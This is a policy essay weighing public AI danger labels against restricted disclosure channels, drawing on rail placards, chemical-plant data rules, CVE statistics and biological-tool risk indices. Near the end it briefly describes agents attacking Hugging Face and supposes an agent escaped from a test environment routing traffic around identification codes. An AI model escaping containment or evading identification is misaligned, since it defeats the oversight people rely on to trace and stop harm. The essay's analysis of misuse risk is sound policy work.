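The worst accident during the dispute happened in Graniteville, South Carolina, at about 2:39 a.m. on 6 January 2005. A freight train ran onto a side track because another crew had left a switch in the wrong position. It hit a parked train, and one of its three chlorine cars broke open. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192* (2005), nine people died from inhaling chlorine, about 554 went to hospital with breathing difficulties, and about 5,400 had to leave their homes for several days.

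Graniteville is poor evidence that placards save lives, although it became the strongest symbol of the case for them. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the fire chief drove through the gas on his way to the scene and had to retreat. The county's director of emergency services suspected chlorine but wasn't sure at first. The agency's account does not mention anyone reading a placard, which would have been hard to do from a safe distance at night through a cloud of gas. Jeff Wilkinson of the newspaper The State found that eight of the nine victims had died before rescuers could respond.

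The accident also made the security argument more persuasive. One accidentally broken car had emptied a small town, and anyone who read the news could learn what an attack on a chlorine car could do.

### Chertoff's decision

The Transportation Security Administration, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that had wanted further study, commissioned an independent review of up to ten alternatives to placards. The review was to compare their speed and accuracy, cost, training time, and compatibility with the Canadian and Mexican railways. The Center for Effective Government reported that the review found that responders used placards to react quickly and appropriately, and that no technology then available could effectively replace them.

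On 7 April 2005 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff, announced at a dinner for the fire services that his department recommended keeping the placards. He acknowledged "risks on both sides" (Chertoff, 2005, *Remarks by Secretary of Homeland Security Michael Chertoff*). He said there was a real risk that a placard might give an attacker "a target or a bulls-eye", but that responders had to know what they were facing, in ordinary derailments as well as terrorist attacks.

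His solution was for the government to strengthen rail security and keep the placards until some technology could both warn responders adequately and reduce the risk of an attack. The Department of Homeland Security (2005) said it had already given $150 million to rail and transit operators and set up a joint task force on tracking shipments and hardening rail cars.

Chertoff gave no estimate of how likely an attack was or how many lives the placards saved. He was also speaking to the group that had lobbied hardest for the placards, and he presented the decision as proof that he listened to its members. His reasoning still seems sound. The benefit of placards was regular and fairly easy to understand, the harm was speculative, and a determined attacker had other ways to find the cars. The government could also reduce the danger of an attack without taking anything away from fire crews.

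The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (2008) required railroads to compile yearly data on certain shipments of materials that are explosive, radioactive or poisonous to inhale, and to use them to analyse the safety and security risks of their routes.

### Oil trains and electronic records

A related dispute began in 2014, after a series of fires on trains carrying crude oil from the Bakken oilfield in the northern United States. Responders wanted to know before an accident which trains came through their towns. In May the Transportation Department ordered railroads to notify state emergency commissions about any train carrying at least a million gallons of this oil, or roughly 35 tank cars. The railroads had to name the routes and estimate how many such trains would cross each county per week.

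Earthjustice's *Administrative Appeal of the Final Rule* (2015) reports that the railroads then asked the states to sign confidentiality agreements, but most refused, and several began to post the notices online. In Pennsylvania, an open-records office rejected the claim that publication would make the trains a terrorist target, noting that the notices contained general statistics and no technical details of vulnerable infrastructure.

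The Transportation Department at first preferred confidentiality. By October 2014, after consulting the Department of Homeland Security, it had found "no basis to conclude" that publication harmed transport security, and that the railroads had documented no commercial harm. But a rule in May 2015 appeared to replace the notices with a more secretive system designed for counter-terrorism. Responders, local governments and senators protested, and within weeks the department promised that the original order would stay in force.

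Earthjustice was a party to this dispute and wanted the information public, so its account is not neutral. The department's finding also meant only that officials knew of no harm, not that there was none. But these notices resemble AI danger labels more than placards do in one way, because responders use them to prepare rather than to identify what is in front of them. A fire department could plan its training from a weekly count by county, but the count was of little use to someone who wanted to know when the next train would pass.

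The electronic system that Chertoff had hoped for took much longer. In December 2015, Congress ordered railroads to create real-time electronic records of their trains' contents, but the federal regulator did not complete the rule until June 2024. Railroads now have to keep a current record of the hazardous cargo on each train and provide it to responders. The records supplement the placards, which federal rules still require. The regulator also publishes a guide, *Identifying Hazardous Materials in Your Community*, that teaches residents what the placards mean.

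### Worst-case data for chemical plants

Congress reached a different compromise on chemical plants. A plant that holds large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a plan that describes a worst-case accident, including how far a release could travel and how many people live within that distance. In the late 1990s the EPA intended to put this information online. Security officials objected that anyone could then search nationwide for the plants whose failure would endanger the most people.

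In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which blocked the public release of the worst-case data for up to a year while the government assessed the danger and the benefit of publication. Both assessments seem likely to have been right. The Justice Department concluded in 2000 that posting the data online would increase the risk of an attack, and the EPA concluded that publicity would encourage plants to prevent accidents.

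The rules that followed allow people to read the data on paper in supervised federal reading rooms. Visitors must show identification, and they may take notes but not make photocopies. They may look up ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus the plants near where they live or work. About 15,000 plants filed plans in the early years, so one person reading ten a month would need 125 years to read them all.

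A resident can therefore learn about a nearby plant, but compiling a national ranking of the deadliest plants would take a very long time. A group could divide up the reading, but its members would leave their names in the reading rooms. The restriction works because residents and attackers usually want different information from the same data.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI danger label is in most ways more dangerous than a rail placard because it identifies a possible tool rather than a possible target. Someone who picks out a chlorine car has to attack it where it stands and can harm only the people nearby, and the railroad can guard or reroute the car. A misuser can turn the same model against any number of victims anywhere. The AI label is less dangerous in one respect, because a full chlorine car already contains everything needed to poison a town, while someone who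 has found a dangerous model may still have to do most of the work, especially in biology.

A rail placard also reaches fewer people than an AI label on a website. Only those near the track can read the placard, and the car may be in another state the next day. Anyone in the world can read the AI label for as long as it stays up, and can sort a list of models by grade. This counts against publishing such a list, which is more like the online database of chemical plants that Congress blocked than the placards that Chertoff kept.

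An AI label helps responders less in an emergency than a rail placard does, because the label usually isn't at the scene. This weakens the case for AI labels as emergency signs, but the hospital's network administrator could still use a grade to prepare for a type of event, as fire departments do with the oil-train notices.

Another important difference is that trains derail by accident, so placards would be worth having even if no terrorist ever looked at a rail car. Most of the benefit of an AI danger label depends on somebody trying to misuse a model. The more misusers there are, the more good and harm the label does. Conrad's contrast between certain deaths and a theoretical terrorist therefore doesn't apply to biology, where the benefit is about as speculative as the harm. It applies better to cyber attacks, because patches also protect hospitals from the intruders they already face.

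A tank car also can't be copied, and if somebody steals one, the railroad can notice that it is missing. A developer whose model has been copied still has the model and may never find out. Once an open-weight model is on thousands of computers, nobody can guard or reroute it, so Chertoff's solution of keeping the sign and protecting the car can't be used. This makes it more important to warn responders, but it also makes a warning more harmful if it leads misusers to a copy. Closed models are more like tank cars, because a developer can still protect them with access checks after publishing a grade.

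The Transportation Department argued that people planning an attack don't need placards to identify dangerous rail cars. This reasoning applies well to famous AI models, which anyone can find, but fails for little-known biological tools, which are much harder to identify than rail cars with recognisable features and fixed routes. The precedent therefore supports public grades for well-known models much more than for obscure tools.

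Chertoff was also deciding whether to remove a system that fire services had spent some forty years building and that other countries used too. Removing it would have meant retraining more than a million people. This gave his department a good reason to make the placards' critics prove their case, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to introduce a label for AI. The fire chiefs' conditions for a new system would also be a reasonable test for an AI label. Somebody would have to show that the label works, pay for it, and train the people expected to act on it. So far nobody has done any of this for hospitals or fire departments.

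## Weighing the benefit of a label against its cost

The officials who kept the placards on rail cars weighed the benefits and risks without quantifying either. Computer security experts have debated a similar choice for decades, because publishing a software flaw helps programmers fix it but also helps attackers exploit it. Their debate has produced a lot of data and some general conditions under which publishing protects people.

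### When disclosure helps defenders more

The legal scholar Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while the military says "loose lips sink ships". Swire asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Answering each question with "a little" or "a lot" gives four possible situations.

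| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain: nearly everyone has the information already | Open source: publish it |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: the hard case, where both sides gain |

Secrecy works best against an attacker who gets only one try. A concealed pit may stop the first intruder at a military base, but someone attacking widely sold software can easily try many times and learn from each failure. By this reasoning, silence about a famous chatbot protects nobody for long, because anyone can test what it does, but it protects more when the model is a little-known biological tool, because testing hundreds of such tools takes time and skill.

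Swire's answer also depends on who the defenders are. An army knows its soldiers and can order them to act, so it loses little by keeping information from everyone else. Disclosure does more good when defenders are numerous and scattered, when nobody can warn them without also informing attackers, and when nobody can give them orders. Canada's banks are closer to the army because their regulator can email their security chiefs, while hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software are closer to the scattered defenders.

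Dave Aitel (2004), in *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, objected to Swire's comparisons with the physical world. He pointed out that people notice when somebody steals a chair but may not know that somebody has hacked them. His objection is also a fair caution about comparing AI labels with placards, but it doesn't refute the four-way table, which works without the comparisons.

### Why AI may be a harder case than software

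*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that AI researchers borrowed too much from computer security. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics replied that attackers would build such models anyway, that defenders needed to study them, and that secrecy doesn't work. Two master's students copied GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

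Shevlane and Dafoe think the critics' arguments often hold for software flaws. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so they learn less from publication.

AI misuse often can't be patched the way a software flaw can. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and it worked because people trust a familiar voice, which no patch can change. Some viruses have no vaccine, so knowing more about them does little to help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

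Some researchers reply that defenders can build systems to detect AI-generated speech and text. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that attackers can train their own systems to evade the detectors, and that catching fake voices might require surveillance of telephone calls.

Danger labels allow a better reply to Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, because a label contains only a name and a grade, while a research paper may come with code or trained weights. Many of the attacks that a top cyber grade warns about also exploit software, which defenders can patch, so the argument seems weaker against cyber grades than against biology grades.

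A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but unable to discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call being in a "Goldilocks zone". An example is a trained biologist who has never looked at AI tools.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like their whole field to make. For labels, that means judging a rule for all models of a certain kind instead of one announcement at a time. A developer might say that one more label does no harm because newspapers will name the model anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in a field could use it.

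### A simple comparison

Let *B* be the harm that a public label prevents in a year and *C* the harm that it adds:

*B* = incidents × chance that the label changes the response × harm avoided

*C* = misusers who did not already know × added chance that they use the model × their chance of success × harm per success

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that attackers would break into 50 hospitals a year using models like the labeled one. The label leads one in ten of those hospitals to take precautions in time, and each of the five saves $2 million, so *B* is $10 million. The label also informs 100 people with bad intentions about the model, making each of them 4 percentage points more likely to attack a hospital with it. Half of these additional attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million, so *C* is $4 million. The public label therefore does $6 million more good than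 harm.

A restricted channel gives the same information only to vetted responders. It keeps a share *r* of the benefit, because it misses some responders, and lets through a share *l* of the cost, because some of the information leaks. It beats the public label when

(1 − *l*)*C* > (1 − *r*)*B*

The left side is the harm that secrecy avoids, and the right side is the protection it gives up. If a fifth of the cost remains despite secrecy (*l* = 0.2), secrecy avoids $3.2 million of harm. Secrecy is then worthwhile only if the channel loses less than $3.2 million of the $10 million benefit, so the break-even value of *r* is 0.68.

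| Option | Harm prevented ($ million) | Harm added ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public label | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Restricted channel, *r* = 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Restricted channel, *r* = 0.68 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Restricted channel, *r* = 0.5 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

If *C* is larger than *B*, the public label is worse than silence, so the restricted channel should be compared with silence instead. It is better than silence when *rB* is larger than *lC*. If *C* is $12 million, for example, *r* only has to exceed 0.24.

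The break-even value depends on the ratio of *C* to *B*, so some of the unknowns partly cancel out. If there are twice as many misusers as expected, the number of incidents and the number of people who learn from the label may both double, which would leave the choice between the two channels unchanged.

#### How much a restricted channel keeps

The value of *r* depends on which responders are on the list. Suppose banks would get 40% of the benefit and the channel reaches all of them, while hospitals and small firms would get the other 60% and the channel reaches a fifth of them. Then *r* is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and the public label is better in the example above.

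Experience with counter-terrorism suggests that such channels miss many people. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, surveyed 186 American homeland security officials. In February 2009, after more than seven years of efforts to improve information sharing, some still complained that too little information reached police and first responders.

Shapiro and Siegel also point out that a private warning may lose the benefit of public pressure to spend more on security. The owner of a chemical plant would pay for repairs after an attack but probably not for the neighbours' medical care, so he has reason to spend too little on security. If the public knows about the weakness, it can press him to spend more. Hospital patients could similarly ask about old equipment after a public warning, but not after a confidential one.

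For people on the list, however, a private channel can provide more than a label. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before any public release of the model. If enough defenders get such early access, *r* can even exceed 1.

Leaks also do more harm when the secret can't be replaced. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from a Princeton research centre, explains that cryptographers rely on secret keys instead of secret methods because a leaked key can be replaced. If a list of hazardous biological tools leaks, nobody can swap the tools for others. Anyone estimating *l* should therefore count leaks over several years.

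### What decides each case

For a closed frontier model with restricted access (case A), *C* is small because most misusers already know about the model and few can get it. If access checks reduce *C* to $0.5 million in the example, a restricted channel would have to keep 96% of the benefit to do better than a public label. The result depends mainly on whether responders act on the label, which is uncertain. If only one hospital in 200 did, *B* would also fall to $0.5 million and the label would have no net benefit. The reaction to Mythos Preview suggests that banks do respond, but there is little evidence about hospitals.

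The original figures reasonably approximate a capable open-weight general model (case B). Misusers have usually heard of such a model already, so the result depends mostly on how many of them the grade persuades to attack with it. With *r* at 0.52, the public label is better if it raises each person's chance of attacking with the model by less than 6 percentage points, but nobody has measured that increase.

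Case C is a little-known biological tool that anyone can download. Few people can use it, but the possible harm is enormous. Suppose that a public label informs two people with the right training, that each is then 1% more likely to misuse the tool, that 1% of such attempts succeed, and that a success does $10 billion of damage. *C* is then $2 million a year. Suppose also that *B* is $5 million and that a private message to DNA synthesis firms and hosting sites keeps 90% of it. Using this restricted channel instead of a public label avoids $1.6 million of harm and gives up $0.5 million of protection, so it is the better choice.

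If only 0.1% of attempts succeed, secrecy avoids only $0.16 million of harm, and the public label is the better choice. Secrecy becomes better above a success rate of about 0.3%. The novice laboratory trial can't show which rate is right, because it tested beginners and the concern here is trained people.

### What happened after people published software flaws

Computer security has long had public labels for software flaws. Most known flaws get an identifier, called a CVE number, and a severity score from 0 to 10. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. The name on an AI danger label is like the CVE number and the grade is like the severity score, but AI has no established counterpart to the catalogue.

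The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE numbers for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). That is more than double the 48,150 that another count gives for the whole of 2025. No hospital can deal with this many flaws at once, and a severity score is a poor guide to where to start. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) points out that the score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system.

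Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that CISA gave up fixed deadlines for patches in June 2026. It now wants organisations to start with flaws that attackers already exploit and machines reachable from the internet. An AI capability grade doesn't show whether criminals are using the model, just as a severity score doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. The hospital's administrator would set better priorities if she had that information too.

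#### How attackers respond to publication

Attackers read what defenders publish. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 flaws that attackers had secretly exploited for an average of 312 days. After publication, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. This is the best evidence that *C* can be large even when some attackers already know about a flaw. But attackers had already found these flaws worth using, so the increase for a typical flaw is probably much smaller.

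Measurements of how quickly attacks follow publication vary widely. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days for 43 serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports VulnCheck's median for 495 exploited flaws as 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. SecurityBrief's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026) reports an average of minus one day from another company, Qualys. The companies track different flaws, and an average can fall below zero if attackers exploit some flaws long before publication.

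In VulnCheck's data, attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws by the day the CVE number appeared. Publishing the number can't have tipped off those first attackers. However, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some of these flaws had already appeared in public advisories without a number (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026).

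Attackers also ignore most published flaws. Google's researchers saw attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws published in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). VulnCheck puts the share at 1.4%, but it divides the number of all newly exploited flaws, including old ones, by the number published in the same period. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, advises against dividing one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

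Even so, attacks have grown much more slowly than the number of published flaws. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025. Attackers apparently don't benefit in proportion to the length of the list, perhaps because they lack the time to use every entry. A short list of the most dangerous entries would save them time, so publishing one would pose the attention hazard again.

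Google's researchers think attackers could be using language models to study patches and announcements and turn them into attacks faster, which would make publishing a flaw more harmful. But *The Oracle's Gambit* argues that AI agents also let different people find the same flaw independently and with little effort, and an attacker who can do that learns less from publication.

None of these figures measures *B*. Security companies can count attacks that follow publication but not attacks that patches prevented, so the data can make publishing look worse than it is.

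### Patching a flaw and recalling a model

Software experts usually accept the rise in attacks because it is temporary. People who find a flaw normally tell the software's maker first and publish once the maker has had time to write a patch. Each computer that gets the patch is safe from that flaw, so publication does less harm as the patch spreads.

Publication is harder to defend when no patch is coming. In 2026 VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller whose maker had stopped issuing patches in March. Clubic reports that the first attempt to exploit one of the flaws came 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the American vulnerability database. Owners can disconnect the controller from the internet and plan to replace it, but they can't fix the flaws.

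A dangerous capability in downloaded weights is like a software flaw without a patch, because the developer can't recall the copies. The risk that the label helps misusers therefore lasts until better models make the labelled one obsolete. Defenders can at least repair the software that a model would attack, but they have no equally quick way to protect people from a biological weapon. The record of software disclosure gives some support to public cyber grades, but almost none to public grades for biological tools.

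### How far to trust the sums

Many of the probabilities in such a calculation are guesses. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, complained that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that a defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions. Swire replied that he agreed.

Errors can also multiply. *C* is the product of four factors, so if each is three times too high, *C* is 81 times too high. The errors may well go in the same direction, because someone who overrates a model will probably overestimate both how many people will use it and how often they will succeed. The incidents may be connected too. If one model helps attackers hit fifty hospitals on the same day, patients may have nowhere else to go, whereas fifty intrusions spread over a year are manageable.

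Rare catastrophes make averages especially unreliable. The $2 million a year in case C is the average loss from a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion. At the lower success rate, that chance is 1 in 50,000. The chance of a whole century without an attack is about 98% at the higher rate and 99.8% at the lower, so people could hardly learn from experience which rate is right, even though the choice of channel depends on it.

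Still, some answers stay the same even when an estimate is far off. If *C* in case A is three times the estimate, a restricted channel has to keep 88% of the benefit instead of 96%, but 88% is still far more than the 52% in the example. But in case C, a threefold error in the chance of success is almost enough to reverse the answer.

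## Ways to warn responders while telling misusers less

For a little-known biological tool, the choice between a public label and a private message depended on a success rate that nobody knows. A better design could make that choice matter less by withholding the tool's name, its grade or the state of its safeguards, or by telling some readers before others. Several organisations already withhold some information, mostly for biological tools.

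### Publishing grades without names

The Global Risk Index, by RAND's European branch and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, grades biological tools without naming them. According to Zakaria, the researchers defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 890 tools in the scientific literature. Experts suggested another 196 and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The researchers judged that 367 of these might have frontier capabilities. They picked 57 for assessment to cover a range of tasks, types of tool and capabilities relevant to misuse.

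They scored each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores. Thirteen tools came out Red, which on this index means action is recommended. Another 15 came out Amber, which according to RAND calls for a case-by-case follow-up assessment, and the remaining 29 need no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that 61.5% of the Red tools, or eight of the 13, are fully open source.

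A Red grade partly reflects how easily someone could get the tool, because availability counts towards the score. A list of the Red tools would therefore be even more useful to a misuser than a list based on capability alone, and the index doesn't include one. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this omission as a deliberate attempt to avoid an information hazard. No reason appears on RAND's project page or in Zakaria's slides, but this is by far the most plausible explanation.

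A public-health planner loses little without the tools' names. The published results show that nearly a quarter of the assessed tools are Red, that most of the 57 had appeared within the previous 18 months, and that they come from 24 countries. That is enough to argue for a larger budget for detecting outbreaks. A site that hosts tools for download can do almost nothing with the same results, because it doesn't know which files to restrict.

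An even more general approach is to grade types of capability instead of tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) grades each type by how relevant it is to misuse, how accessible it is and how bad the consequences could be. It rates AI agents that carry out laboratory work High, because the risk grows with their autonomy, and ordinary data analysis Low. A misuser learns less from this than from a graded list of tools. But, as al-Zawahiri's memo suggests, even a warning about a whole class of weapons can attract interest.

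Withholding the name is mostly pointless for a closed frontier model (case A) or a famous open-weight model (case B). If a government announced that an unnamed American closed model had reached the top cyber level, anyone who followed the news could narrow it down to a few candidates, and probably to one. A little-known biological tool (case C) would be harder to identify because there are more than a thousand others.

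#### How long the names stay hidden

Manlangit and colleagues wanted to know which American and British laws covered the tools in the index, so they needed some idea of what the tools were. At a hackathon in April 2026, they built a substitute list from public data. They started with 361 protein-engineering models in a database kept by Epoch AI and assigned 103 of them to countries based on where each paper's corresponding author worked. Of these, 42 were American and 11 were British. They published the counts but withheld the files that link particular tools to risks.

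They describe their list as a proxy for the index's list, which they had not uncovered. It covers only one of the index's eight categories and two of its 24 countries, and it misses several influential models that the database omits or files under another heading. The list could still shorten a search for Red models. If four of its 53 models were Red, for example, someone trying them in random order would need about 11 attempts on average to reach one, compared with about 81 when searching all 1,131 tools, 13 of which are Red.

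A misuser would also need training to recognise a Red tool. Withholding the names therefore works best against people who could do little with them. A competent specialist could probably make a fair guess at the names already, and secrecy again most slows a trained biologist from a neighbouring field. Nobody has measured the delay, but it seems safer to assume it lasts months or a few years than to expect the names to stay secret.

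Epoch AI makes the opposite choice. Its *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* introduces a public list that names 1,196 models but omits information about their safeguards. Researchers with a legitimate interest can request that information. Villalobos and Atanasov applied the same policy to a smaller edition in 2025, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*.

This redaction hides less than it seems to, because Epoch AI also reports that only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards. Among models other than frontier chatbots, the share is 1.4%, so a misuser who assumed that a given biological tool had no documented safeguards would almost always be right. Withholding the details still makes sense for the few tools that have safeguards, since a description of how a filter works may help someone get around it. But if nearly every entry in a column is the same, publishing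 the total reveals most of the entries. Designers of a danger label would have the same problem if they withheld the grades in a field where nearly every tool was Red.

Restricted material can also become public by accident. Several of Zakaria's slides are on a public website although they are marked "not cleared for public release". The slides contain counts and recommendations but no tool names, and the marking may be left over from an earlier draft.

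#### RAND's planned observatory

RAND is turning the index into a permanent service called the Risk Index Observatory. Software will eventually search the web for new tools, and a specialised language model will read their technical descriptions and help decide which ones experts should review first. Summaries and charts will be on a public website, but only trusted governments will have access to the detailed dashboards and assessments.

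This resembles the private message that came out best in the earlier calculations for case C, but that message went to DNA synthesis firms and hosting sites, which can act on it. Governments seldom run such firms or sites. If an official learns that a tool is Red and tells no one, almost all of the warning's benefit is lost, however good the assessment was. Zakaria also mentions briefings for industry, which could partly solve this problem.

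RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They would enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and receive an estimate of its risk with suggested safeguards. This could identify dangerous tools before release, while developers can still restrict them. But if anyone could use the calculator, a misuser could enter the published characteristics of existing tools and get something like the grades that the index withholds. RAND could prevent most of this by requiring developers to register, or by having the calculator give advice without a score.

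### Coordinated disclosure

In 2024, policy researchers proposed a restricted channel for reporting dangerous capabilities in general, modelled on how people report software flaws privately before publishing them. Whoever finds a capability, whether the developer, a hired tester or an independent researcher, reports it to a coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator judges how serious the capability is and passes the report to the agency responsible for that type of danger. That agency brings in the defenders, who could include other AI companies, data-centre operators or DNA synthesis firms. The public hears about the capability only after the defenders have had as much time as possible to prepare.

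In one of the proposal's examples, a company notices partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The coordinator forwards the company's report to CISA, which repeats the tests and alerts the National Security Council. The company tightens its security against theft. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in several critical sectors and get them patched. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

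Anthropic's Project Glasswing worked similarly, but the company chose the defenders itself and announced the model at the start. A government coordinator might have included the European banks that Anthropic turned away, or at least had to explain why it left them out.

The procedure gives responders time only while misusers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. It suits closed models because their developers control access. The developer of an open-weight model would have to report before posting the weights, because misusers would soon have the model and know what it can do. An obscure biological tool is openly available from the start, so the procedure depends entirely on keeping the tool's name quiet. The proposal's best option for such tools is for governments to track their progress and build up countermeasures gradually.

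#### What exists now

Parts of such a system exist, but they are poorly connected. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI test new models, sometimes before release, as they did with Kimi K3. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its member companies had agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Most makers of biological tools are not members. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that fairly many research groups in several jurisdictions build these tools, which makes self-regulation less likely to succeed than among a few chatbot companies.

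California's Office of Emergency Services acts somewhat like a coordinator for AI incidents. Under SB 53, developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

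Hospitals, DNA synthesis firms and hosting sites are not on that list. The duty also concerns incidents, so a company that found a dangerous capability in a test would not normally have to report it this way if nothing had gone wrong. By the time an incident occurs, responders may have already lost the months of preparation time that make a danger grade valuable.

#### Leaks, delays and small responders

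The more people a restricted channel reaches, the more likely it is to leak. If each organisation on a list has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, and leaks are independent, the chance that all *n* organisations keep it secret for the year is 0.999ⁿ. With 50 recipients, the chance of a leak is about 5% in one year and 22% over five. With 1,000 recipients, it is 63% in the first year. The leak rate is invented, but the comparison shows why a channel that works for gatekeepers can't simply be extended to every hospital.

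The coordinator could reduce the damage by giving each recipient only what it needs. A hosting site needs to know about the tools on its own pages. A DNA synthesis firm may not need the names of any tools if someone else has checked whether its screening software can recognise what the worrying ones can design. The hospital's network administrator needs a deadline for being ready and a list of things to do, neither of which has to be secret.

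Vetting takes time, which is a serious objection when the warning is urgent. The published assessment of Kimi K3 came about a week before the planned release of its weights, and a coordinator who started checking applicants that week would have approved most of them too late. Responders would have to enrol in advance. A light check is faster but weaker. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) mentions a large database of virus genomes that asks users for an institutional email address and their agreement to its terms. That keeps out casual visitors, but a malicious university employee could easily pass the check.

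Small responders are the hardest to include in a restricted channel. In the earlier example, the channel would have had to reach nearly half of the hospitals and small firms, instead of a fifth, to match a public label. Sector bodies can help. Health-ISAC, for example, circulates threat warnings among hospitals and other health organisations. But its members pay fees, so the hospitals with the smallest security budgets are the most likely to be left out. A coordinator would probably still need to issue a public warning for them, without the details sent through the restricted channel.

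### Codes that only responders can look up

In the European Union, many household cleaners, glues and other hazardous mixtures carry a 16-character code called a unique formula identifier. The maker generates the code from its VAT number and a number for the mixture, and submits the composition to an official body that passes it to poison centres. If a child swallows the product, a parent can read the code over the phone and the centre can look up what is in it. A competitor can't work out the recipe from the code.

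An AI version would attach a code to each model, and a vetted responder could enter the code in a register to see the model's danger grade. A misuser who saw the code would learn nothing from it. A body such as AISI or RAND's observatory could run the register, since somebody has to assign the grades anyway.

Poison centres would gain little from an AI version of the code on a bottle because, unlike a bottle, the model carrying the code is rarely near the patient. The code would be more useful to people who handle the model itself, such as staff at a hosting site, a company about to install it, or investigators who have seized a laptop containing it.

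European law requires the code only on hazardous mixtures, so its presence is a sign of danger. That does no harm on a bottle of drain cleaner, which already has warning symbols beside the code. But if only dangerous AI models had codes, misusers would look for models with codes, so harmless models would need them too. A site could assign codes automatically on upload, but experts could grade only a tiny share of the models, and many lookups would have to return "not graded".

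The register would also have to stop people from looking up every code in turn. The reading rooms for American chemical-plant data prevent this kind of search with a monthly limit. At ten lookups a month, someone would need more than nine years to check all 1,131 tools in RAND's collection. A hosting site might receive thousands of uploads a day, so it would need bulk access. Its staff could then compile the whole list, and the register's operator would have to trust them.

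Copies are also a problem because anyone can delete a code from a file before uploading it again. A site could instead compute a fingerprint from the model's weights and check whether the register contains it, but a standard fingerprint changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. Epoch AI found that 253 of its 1,196 biology models are adaptations of an existing model, so this would happen often even when nobody is trying to hide a model. Fingerprints would catch exact copies, and people would have to check the rest.

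A code could let a hosting site hold back a dangerous upload of an obscure biological tool without anyone publishing a list of dangerous tools. A code for a famous open-weight model would hide nothing important, though it might help a company identify the model inside a product it has bought.

A code that identifies the agent might do more good for closed models. If each agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had sent such a code with its network traffic, the staff could have called OpenAI on the first day. Because the code would contain no danger grade, it would be nearly useless to misusers. But an agent that has escaped from a test environment may well send its traffic by a route that doesn't add the code.

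### Labels combined with access limits

Developers of closed models can follow Chertoff's approach by publishing a high grade and restricting access to the capability behind it. OpenAI did this with Astra by limiting the full cyber functions to a small group of testers and setting the public version to refuse advanced cyber requests. Similarly, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic keeps protein design and other research-biology capabilities of its most capable model out of general access.

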